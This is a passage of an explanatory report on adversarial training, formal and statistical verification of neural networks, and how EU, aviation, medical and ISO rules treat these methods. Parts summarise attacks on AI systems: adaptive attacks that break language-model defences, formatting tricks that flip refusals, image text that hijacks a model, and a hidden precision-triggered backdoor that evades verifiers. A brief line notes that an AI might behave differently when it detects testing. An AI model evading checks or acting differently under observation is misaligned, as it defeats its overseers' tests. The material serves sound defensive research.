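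Size also seems to help without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks, which didn't use the models' weights and had no ε limit, included coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, noise, and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack, fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

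By their formula for data, moving from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the attack success rate from about 36% to about 23%. But models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so neither slope measures the effect of one factor alone. Careful data selection also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data were almost as robust.

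These attacks are visible changes chosen without gradients, so the results don't show how the 36 models would do against PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three copies of one medium-sized network on images with geometric patterns. The copies handled new pattern shapes but not new colours. Adversarial training protects mainly against attacks similar to those used in training, and a larger model doesn't remove this basic weakness.

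As networks grow, empirical robust accuracy tends to rise, but certified accuracy tends to fall unless the engineer trains the network to be verifiable.

### Text has no agreed ε

For images, ε roughly measures how much a picture has changed, but text has no equivalent measure. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and may turn a safe dose into a fatal one, whereas a complete rewording can leave the meaning unchanged. A perturbation set based on the number of changed characters would include the dose change but exclude the rewording. Sets based on a model's internal representations, like the boxes in safeNLP, contain points that don't correspond to any sentence.

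The other half of a property, the condition on the output, is also missing for a chatbot. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write "the score for 'clear of conflict' is at most 1,500". A chatbot's rule might be that it must never help anyone make a weapon, but whether an answer breaks that rule depends on its meaning, the earlier conversation and what the user already knows. A second network could judge the answers, but then the proof would only show that the two networks agree.

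There are also far too many possible inputs to cover. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Small differences between prompts also matter. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

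Developers can apply adversarial training to language models because it needs only examples of attacks and of good answers, not a complete rule. Attacks are harder to compute than for images because a token can't be changed in small steps. Training programs either search through possible token swaps, which is slow, or slightly change the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2025) examines how robustness changes with model size. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of the results, larger language models aren't consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, extra computation currently helps the attacker more than the defender. But it helps the defender more as models grow, so the balance might eventually shift in the defender's favour.

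Reported successes of language-model defences have needed the same scrutiny as those of the image defences of 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, including some based on adversarial training. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

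Results are better for models that combine text with images, where ε is still meaningful for the image. McDonald and colleagues compared three related models that answer questions about pictures. Under attack, the model without adversarial training answered 0% of one set of questions correctly, the one with light adversarial training 23%, and the one with heavy adversarial training 61%.

Another experiment tested whether instructions in the prompt could protect a model from attack. The prompt told each model to ignore any text in the image, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with heavy adversarial training, but the attack still succeeded within 300 steps on the model without it.

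Longer reasoning showed a similar pattern. One model with 20 billion parameters gained little robustness from extra reasoning until McDonald and colleagues gave its image-reading part some adversarial training. A model seems to have to represent an attacked image roughly correctly before more computation can help. This is a reason for developers of large models to keep adversarial training even if they also rely on newer defences.

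### Guarantees from sampling

When a proof isn't feasible, an engineer can still get a weaker guarantee by running the network many times. This works for networks of any size because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that a guarantee becomes possible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The new classifier adds random noise to every input value, runs the original network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change to the input of total length less than

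R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre below which a bell curve has the share p of its area.

Around the point (1, 0.5), the toy network outputs label A wherever x2 is positive, except at inputs too far away to affect the result. With σ = 0.25, x2 is two standard deviations above zero, so the network outputs A on 97.7% of noisy copies. The formula gives R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The two match because the boundary is a straight line, the least favourable shape for a given p. With any other shape and the same p, the answer would stay the same to at least that distance.

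The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier, so the device must run the network many times for each decision. The network also has to work well on noisy inputs, which usually means training it on them.
- The engineer can only estimate p from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, R rises to about 0.95.
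- The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all inputs. Changing each of n values by ε gives a length of ε·√n, so the same R allows a smaller ε when there are more inputs.

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. This was a major advance because no exact verifier could handle ImageNet networks at a comparable radius. But a photograph has about 150,000 values, so if they all change equally, each can change by only a third of 1/255. Smoothing works with any number of parameters, but the number of inputs still limits what it can certify.

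Levy and Perl's tool, RoMA, provides a different kind of statistical certificate by estimating how likely a random change to an input is to cause an error. It randomly samples inputs within ε of a given one and records the highest score any wrong label gets for each sample. Then it fits a normal distribution to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and calculates the probability that a wrong label's score exceeds a chosen threshold. On the ACAS Xu networks, the estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

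RoMA's estimate is useful for sensor noise, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who won't choose changes at random. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attacks. RoMA also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which is a strong assumption for rare failures. Levy and Perl cite an aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours for the most critical functions. To show by plain sampling, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one random change in a billion causes an error, an engineer would need about three billion samples without a single error. RoMA uses far fewer because it extends the fitted curve to about six standard deviations, where it has no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, and give language models with typing errors as an example.

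The 2025 competition shows that treating such an estimate as a proof can produce wrong answers. The tool NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, while α,β-CROWN found 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. All 19 NNV answers that the organisers counted as wrong under the small tolerance were among these 190. That 10% error rate might be acceptable for an estimate with a stated confidence level, but not for a proof.

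### Could proofs cover much more capable AI?

Some researchers hope to get formal guarantees for powerful AI systems by proving something other than the behaviour of a huge network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Christian Szegedy, who led the first paper on adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex, are among its authors. The approach has three parts:

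- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model

The vancomycin controller is a small example. Its world model is the formula for the drug's concentration, its specification is the upper limit, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier. In one version of the proposal, a large AI system designs a controller like this one and finds the proof. People then use only the controller, so nobody has to verify the large system.

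The argument for this approach is based on the limits of testing. A capable system will meet situations that no test included, and it might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A proof covers every situation in the model, and outsiders can check the proof without trusting the developer, even if an untrusted AI found it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues against relying on formal verification for AI safety. A proof is about symbols, so he argues that it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. He writes that the most serious dangers, such as an engineered disease, depend on human bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail, and whose starting state nobody can measure precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will get good enough at building such models before the dangers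 arrive.

Supporters can answer that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict exactly what will, and that a proof can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. This is a good answer for power grids, vehicles or drug pumps, where engineers already have equations with known errors. For open-ended tasks, world models have the same problem as interval bounds, because a model loose enough to be certainly right may allow so many outcomes that no useful action is provably safe.

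The vancomycin study supports both sides. It shows that the three parts can work together and cover any number of doses, but its world model assumes that patients swallow the drug, and its specification sets no lower limit on the dose. If the world model and specification can both fall short for a controller with five inputs, writing them for a general-purpose assistant looks much harder than the verification itself.

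## What do standards and laws require, and of whom?

As of October 2026, none of the main texts on aircraft, cars, medical devices or high-risk AI in Europe explicitly requires developers to use adversarial training or formal verification. Specialists do treat both as normal defences against altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists them, along with randomized smoothing, among the kinds of defence that have held up best.

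How much these texts require depends on small differences in wording. In documents from ISO, the international standards organisation, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Even a "shall" binds only companies that choose to follow the standard, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A regulator's "should" can be harder to ignore, because the regulator also decides whether to approve the product.

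### The AI Act names the attack but not the defence

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the broadest of these texts. Its strictest rules for small networks apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as being a safety component in the electricity supply, or if it is in a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do.

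Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must withstand people who try to change their behaviour. The technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate" measures to prevent, detect and respond to several named kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

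So the Act requires a response to adversarial examples wherever they are a realistic threat. A company could use adversarial training, input checks or an independent backup, and a verifier can show before release that a network is vulnerable. The Act sets no ε and no minimum robust accuracy. If a dosing controller reads wired sensors inside a locked case, its maker might argue that nobody can tamper with the inputs, but the controller would still have to withstand faults.

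Article 8 could indirectly require adversarial training and formal verification, because compliance has to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A company with a large photograph classifier could fairly answer that nobody can prove much about it. But free tools can prove or disprove many properties of a controller with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in under two minutes, so a company that never ran one may find that hard to justify. No court has tested this reading, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

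Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a related technique, "adversarial testing", but for much larger systems. Companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk must carry out this testing and document it. It involves attacking the model to find failures, which is different from training the model on attacks or proving that it withstands them.

### Who counts as the provider?

Article 16 places the high-risk duties on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must ensure that the system meets the requirements and put it through a conformity assessment before release. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the robustness level the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. For a verified network, the instructions would naturally include the input ranges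 that the proof covers.

The deployer, which uses the finished system, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious incidents. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. The article does not require a deployer, such as a hospital, to run adversarial attacks on a network it bought or to formally verify it.

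A hospital that alters the network may be in a different position. Article 25 turns a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party into the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system
- gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. If a hospital retrains a dosing network on its own patients' data, the weights change and the old proof no longer applies. Unless the original provider had planned for such retraining, the hospital has probably become the new provider and needs new evidence of robustness. The original provider no longer has a provider's responsibilities for the modified system, but it must normally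 cooperate and hand over the necessary information.

Small networks often reach users inside another company's product. If a specialist firm trains a network and a medical device maker sells it as a safety component under its own name, the device maker is the provider. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the device maker needs. Solver-based verification methods need complete access to the network's architecture and weights, as Levy and Perl point out. Without that access, the device maker can attack the network from the outside but can't run these verifiers on it.

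### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider may use another method, but then it must show that the method is good enough. A harmonised standard that named formal verification would therefore put strong pressure on providers to use it without making it compulsory.

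The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for this work, which includes a standard on accuracy and robustness. They missed their original deadline of April 2025 and later set the end of 2026 as the target for the main standards.

Mandarà and Gogni explain in *Digital Omnibus On AI* that the Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. The European Parliament wanted fixed dates, and the final law has them, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

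### Aircraft take a different route

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include the one on adversarial examples but not the provider's duties in Article 16 or the rule on modifications in Article 25. In aviation, the provider's counterpart is the applicant, the company that asks an authority to approve an aircraft, part or system.

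EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Staff at the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, call the requirements high-level and technology-independent. EASA told the same publication that organisations would have to verify performance and robustness, and that it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Safety-related systems would not be allowed to keep learning in service.

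The proposal doesn't bind anyone yet. EASA published it in November 2025 and accepted public comments until the following March. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet replied to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) listed it for 2026, but AVweb still described it as a future step.

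### What EASA already expects

Until there are binding rules, applicants work from EASA's Concept Paper. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA lists objectives that an applicant "should" meet and, for many of them, an anticipated means of compliance. These are the objectives closest to the two methods:

| Objective | What the applicant should verify | Formal methods in the suggested means |
|---|---|---|
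| LM-12 | the trained model is stable throughout its operating conditions | not mentioned |
| LM-13 | the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | "promising" |
| IMP-06 | conversion for the device has not harmed the model's properties | an example of methods "expected to be necessary" |
| IMP-09 | the converted model is stable | not mentioned |
| IMP-10 | the converted model is robust in adverse conditions | not mentioned |

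EASA uses "stability" to mean that ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise don't disrupt the output. Robustness concerns harder conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera. For LM-13, EASA also wants applicants to consider inputs from outside the intended operating conditions and "adversarial" test cases, which aren't based on the system's requirements but might make it behave incorrectly.

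EASA adds that formal methods seem limited to local evaluations for now. That description fits proofs about image classifiers, but it fits a controller with five bounded inputs less well, because a verifier may be able to cover the controller's whole operating region. A proof covering that region would also be strong evidence for LM-12, though EASA doesn't suggest it there.

Under LM-13, EASA describes a form of adversarial training without naming it. It suggests that a solver could search for inputs that break the model, and the applicant could add them to the data and retrain. The word "could" makes this optional. This method is also weaker than PGD training, which runs a new attack before every update, so an applicant who retrained only once would need to attack the new network again.

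EASA comes closest to mandating formal methods in its wording on IMP-06, which covers the conversion errors that TorchLean is meant to avoid. It expects specific verification methods to be necessary and gives formal methods as its example. But its introduction to this stage also lists two alternatives: analyzing the implementation, or rerunning the test data and getting the same results. An applicant could therefore still propose to comply without a formal proof.

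EASA gives applicants more credit for checking a finished network than for training it well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an applicant who wants credit for the training process must have the training tools qualified, meaning formally shown to be trustworthy. EASA prefers applicants to rely on those tools as little as possible and focus on the fixed model that will fly. An applicant may use adversarial training to make a network robust, but must still demonstrate that the finished network is robust.

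EASA states that the Concept Paper isn't definitive guidance. It can still affect a project, because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how one applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had already used this approach with several manufacturers and suppliers and expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Many of the small controllers in verification research learn from rewards instead. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to this kind of training and to more advanced automation. EASA (2026) opened it for comment in June and closed the comment period on 12 August.

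### A shared standard that keeps slipping

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually recognise the same technical standards, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to do the work twice. The standard for ordinary aircraft software is DO-178C. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets an applicant use formal proofs in place of some tests but doesn't require them.

DO-178C doesn't work well for neural networks. One of its measures is how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

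SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. According to the slides for *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot brought about 1,800 comments, public consultation on the draft began in August 2025, and publication was due in June 2026. The standard missed that date, and the project list for EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* group still shows ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

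The draft covers formal methods. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video about their use in the standard, presented by Steve Beland of Boeing and Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace. The slides describe the process as objective-based, which suggests that formal methods will be one accepted way to meet an objective, though only the published text can confirm this.

The first edition leaves out information security, so it may offer little guidance on deliberately crafted inputs. It also leaves out the most critical functions. Aviation assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. EASA also excludes them for now.

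These limits are hard to reconcile with Cofer's view that simple networks could qualify for the most critical functions. There is no agreed way to offer a proof for levels A and B, where one would be most useful. The limits would probably exclude a collision-avoidance network, because manufacturers usually build today's collision-avoidance software to level B.

An applicant who relies on a proof also has to justify trusting the verifier. Under DO-178C, a software tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required check and nobody verifies its output. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their results. A small proof checker could help because it would leave much less software to qualify than a full verifier would.

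### The FAA starts with a single application

The FAA has worked from individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its trial case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA classed the network at level D, which kept the risk low while they worked out what evidence to ask for.

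Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with results from testing it against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper, its document for agreeing on how to handle a new technical question. The outline of the evidence doesn't include adversarial training or a formal proof. Good tests may well be enough for a low-risk network that only gives advice and has few inputs, but this case is a weak precedent for a network that acts on its own.

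The FAA has also told industry which characteristics it expects applicants to measure. These include sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes, and the model's behaviour inside and outside its intended operating conditions. An applicant can use a verifier to prove a limit on sensitivity or can estimate sensitivity from samples.

The FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. EASA is mainly concerned that the standard will arrive too late for EASA's own rules. Formal verification suits the FAA's concern particularly well because it examines the finished network, however it was trained.

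The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, but as a research report it creates no duties for manufacturers. It covers work from 2021 to 2024, including run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation and hands control to a safer one if necessary.

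### Cars, medical devices and ISO's method for proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, is the text that deals most directly with formal verification of neural networks. It gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties. Its requirements apply only once a company decides to use such methods. Following the standard is voluntary, but a customer could make it binding on a supplier by contract.

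For cars, the main text on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI. Developers who follow it must argue, with evidence, that the AI component is safe enough. Adversarial training and formal verification can both support that argument, but neither is compulsory. The AI Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly through each sector's own rules.

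Medical device rules apply to the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats that manufacturers should consider, and lets manufacturers choose the controls. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but US law requires makers of connected devices to give reasonable assurance that the devices are secure against cyberattacks.

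The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to a model and have it approved together with the device. Retraining within the plan doesn't need a new application, but a significant change outside it usually does. For a verified network, the plan could reasonably include rerunning the same proofs after every update.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software "in accordance with the state of the art". It mentions neither adversarial training nor formal verification, but as with the AI Act, a tool that becomes easy to use and widely accepted can raise the standard manufacturers must meet. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, many AI-based medical devices must comply with both laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the indirect route that the AI Act uses for aviation.

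### Should a rule name the method?

Most of these regulators set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them. EASA took this approach even in its project with Collins Aerospace on formal methods, noting that the project's report "does not recommend specific methods or tools".

The history of adversarial training supports this caution. A regulator who wanted to name a technique in 2016 might have chosen one-step adversarial training, which can leave a network with 0% accuracy under a stronger attack. Two years later, Athalye and colleagues fully or partly broke seven of nine newly accepted defences. A developer could also technically comply with a rule but achieve little, for example by running adversarial training with an ε close to zero or proving a property so weak that it provides little evidence of safety.

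Levy and Perl favour statistical certificates over formal verification, and an outside assessor could issue such certificates without access to the weights. But the certificates cover only random disturbances, so they can't show that a system meets Article 15's requirements for resisting deliberate attacks.

Leaving the method open also creates problems for applicants. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets out what developers must achieve, but there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use. A company may therefore spend months on a proof without knowing how much weight regulators will give it. If the FAA and EASA accept different evidence, the company has to do the work twice, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft.

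There is also a case for requiring formal verification specifically. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. If an objective covers the whole operating region, a regulator could therefore ask for a proof. This argument works for a controller with five inputs, but current verifiers can't cover the whole region for a bearing estimator with 400. A general mandate would therefore exclude that network or push its developer towards proving something trivial.

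IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, offers a compromise. Its 2010 edition grades software techniques for four levels of risk, and at the highest level it "highly recommends" formal proof. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but has to explain why. A similar rule for neural networks could require a sound verifier wherever the inputs are few and bounded, or a written justification for not using one. The rule would also have to cover the choice of property and input region, because the proof's value depends on them.

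There is less reason to mandate adversarial training. If a verifier proves that the finished network has the required property, it makes no difference to safety whether the developer used adversarial, certified or ordinary training. A mandate could also do harm, as it would have with the robot that misread gestures after adversarial training.

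## Why must the model's provider apply these methods before deployment?

The AI Act gives most duties to the provider, and there is also a technical case for this. Adversarial training changes a network's weights, and exact verification requires access to them. The company that built the network has the weights, the training data and the training code. A hospital or airline that buys the finished device often has none of these and can only give the device inputs and record its outputs.

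| Work | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attack by trial and error | the ability to run the network |
| Gradient attack, such as PGD | the weights and architecture |
| Exact verification | the weights, the architecture and a written property |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples | the weights, some training data and the right answers |
| Adversarial training from the start | all the training data and the training program |

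*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading verifier's input as a computation graph that lists every elementary operation in order and includes every weight as a fixed number. The verifier computes bounds operation by operation, so it can't work if part of the graph is missing.

Querying a sealed network can't replace this. Suppose a buyer tests a network with one input at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The network's output could include the term

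100 · [ReLU(x − 0.51) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.52) + ReLU(x − 0.53)].

This term is zero everywhere except between 0.51 and 0.53, where it peaks at 1 in the middle, so none of the tests would detect it. Testing more points doesn't help, because a narrower spike fits between any two of them. Passing the tests proves nothing about the inputs in between unless the buyer can test every possible input or knows a limit on how fast the output can change.

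Counterexamples are also most useful to someone who can change the network. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu suggest amplifying them and retraining on the result. A buyer who finds one can report it, block that input or stop using the device, but none of these removes the weakness from the network.

Most of this work has to happen before deployment because it is slow. The verification competition allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query, while an aircraft may need new advice every second.

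### From a failed proof to a repaired network

A provider can combine the two methods in a loop:

1. Write down the properties, including the input ranges and ε, before seeing what the network happens to satisfy.
2. Train the network, and compress it if the device needs a smaller one.
3. Attack it. A single success disproves a property and costs little.
4. Run a verifier on the properties that survive.
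5. Repair the network, using the counterexamples.
6. Verify every property again, including those that held before the repair.
7. Freeze the weights and release only that version.

Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, at the French research institutes SystemX and CEA, published one version of this process in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024). Their pipeline starts with formal evaluation, uses attacks if formal evaluation isn't feasible, and then applies defences or adversarial training if the attacks succeed. In practice, they recommend attacking first when verification takes a lot of computation, because it is too early to verify a network that an attack can already break.

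The pipeline is a proposal, and they leave testing it on industrial systems to future work. It also ends with the defence and doesn't verify the network again. A second verification matters because their list of defences includes gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues repeatedly broke in 2018. Even a repair that works at one point can leave the network wrong at another. When one update of adversarial training fixed the toy network at (1.3, −0.1), the worst point moved to another corner of the square, where the network was still wrong.

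Compression should come before verification. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) tested pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little. Before pruning, complete verifiers mostly failed to reach an answer within ten minutes of processor time on networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections. Removing whole neurons allowed some tools to settle every network in the test, while removing single connections helped much less. Today's verifiers are faster, but pruning first still makes the problem easier, and the proof then applies to the network that will ship.

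A newer method uses the failed proof to guide the repair. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one command per cell. Their tool, ReachECO, computes which states the system can reach. If any are unsafe, it searches for safer commands in the cells just before the failure. If none exist, it goes back another step, since a car, for example, may already be moving too fast to stop. It then changes the commands in only the chosen cells and checks the result.

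On a cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with fine-tuning the whole controller's weights on the failures. Both methods were given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, and both ended with a proof. ReachECO took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells, while fine-tuning took 25 seconds and changed 97%. A third method was given only the definition of a crash and trained for another 200,000 steps, and none of its controllers was safe in every test run.

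A second task, driving a simulated car, shows why the loop needs a verifier as well as tests. The original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the reachability analysis could not rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that some of those cells may have been safe already, because the computed reachable sets are larger than the real ones.

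These controllers have few inputs and an unusual lookup-table design, which make exact local changes easy. Local repair is harder to use in the loop with a ReLU network. In the same study, a method called REASSURE patched a ReLU controller by adding a small network to it, but the verifier didn't support the combined architecture. The patch changed very little of the controller's behaviour, but nobody could prove that it had worked. A provider should therefore choose a repair method that produces a network the verifier supports.

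### One proof, one exact network

The toy network is robust at (1, 0.5) for ε = 0.45, with a lowest margin of 0.1. Suppose someone raises the weight on h2 from 1 to 1.1, so that the margin is h1 − 1.1·h2. The original input still has a margin of 0.95. But at the corner (1.45, 0.05), the margin is 1.5 − 1.54 = −0.04, so the network outputs the wrong label.

The old proof no longer applies, and an ordinary test would probably not reveal the failure. The failing inputs fill less than half a per cent of the square, so 100 random tests would miss them more often than not. A gradient attack would find the corner in one step, but it requires the new weights.

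Rounding is a common source of such changes. To save memory and energy, engineers often quantize a network, which means storing its weights and intermediate values as integers with a few bits each. With F bits after the binary point, each weight becomes the nearest multiple of 1/2^F. Suppose training had given h2 a weight of 1.07. Rounding only that weight has these effects at ε = 0.45:

| Bits after the point | Stored weight | Lowest margin |
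|---|---|---|
| no rounding | 1.07 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 1.0625 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 1.125 | −0.075 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The network is robust with two bits and with four, but not with three. Proofs of robustness at higher and lower precisions therefore don't guarantee robustness at a precision between them.

Lechner (2022), in *Learning Verifiable Representations*, measured how often this happens in a digit classifier with 890 neurons. He compared the classifier in exact arithmetic with five quantized versions, using an exact verifier for each and an ε of 1 or 2 out of 255. These are the results for the 244 digits on which every check finished:

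| Total bits | Robust before, attackable after | Attackable before, robust after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 8 bits, a common choice for small devices, seven digits lost their robustness. At 9 and 10 bits only one did, so the last two rows are too imprecise to compare. Accuracy was little help in detecting this loss. The original network classified 94.7% of test digits correctly, and the 7-bit version still classified more than 90% correctly. A gradient attack on the 7-bit version missed about a tenth of the vulnerable digits.

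The provider can fix this by verifying the quantized network itself, with a tool that models its integer arithmetic. This was slow in Lechner's first experiments, where checking one digit at 8 bits took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes on one processor core. For a larger network, relying on a spare margin, as with 32-bit rounding, may be more practical.

Pruning can preserve one property and break another. Removing h2 from the toy network makes the score for label B always zero. Label A then scores higher everywhere in the square around (1, 0.5), so the old property holds by a wider margin. But at (1, −0.5), the pruning changes the network's output from B to A. Rechecking only the property that seemed fragile would miss this change.

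A network's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a neuron in a digit classifier that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding removes the 1, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They used that difference to switch on a backdoor, a hidden function that makes the network give wrong answers. The classifier was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

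Another of their networks gave different outputs depending on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of the digits correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. None of the ten verifier set-ups they ran on these networks detected the precision backdoor.

An ordinary network has no such neuron, so its outputs usually differ only slightly between machines, and a spare margin can cover the difference. The result matters more to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier, because a standard verifier run on the supplied weights may miss a deliberate backdoor. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can give a valid guarantee if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier matches that order, precision and rounding exactly. Whoever does the proof must therefore know the hardware and software the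 network will run on.

### Proving it again for less

When a provider changes a verified network, the verifier can save time by reusing parts of the old proof. If every change required a completely new proof, providers would be tempted to skip verifying the network again.

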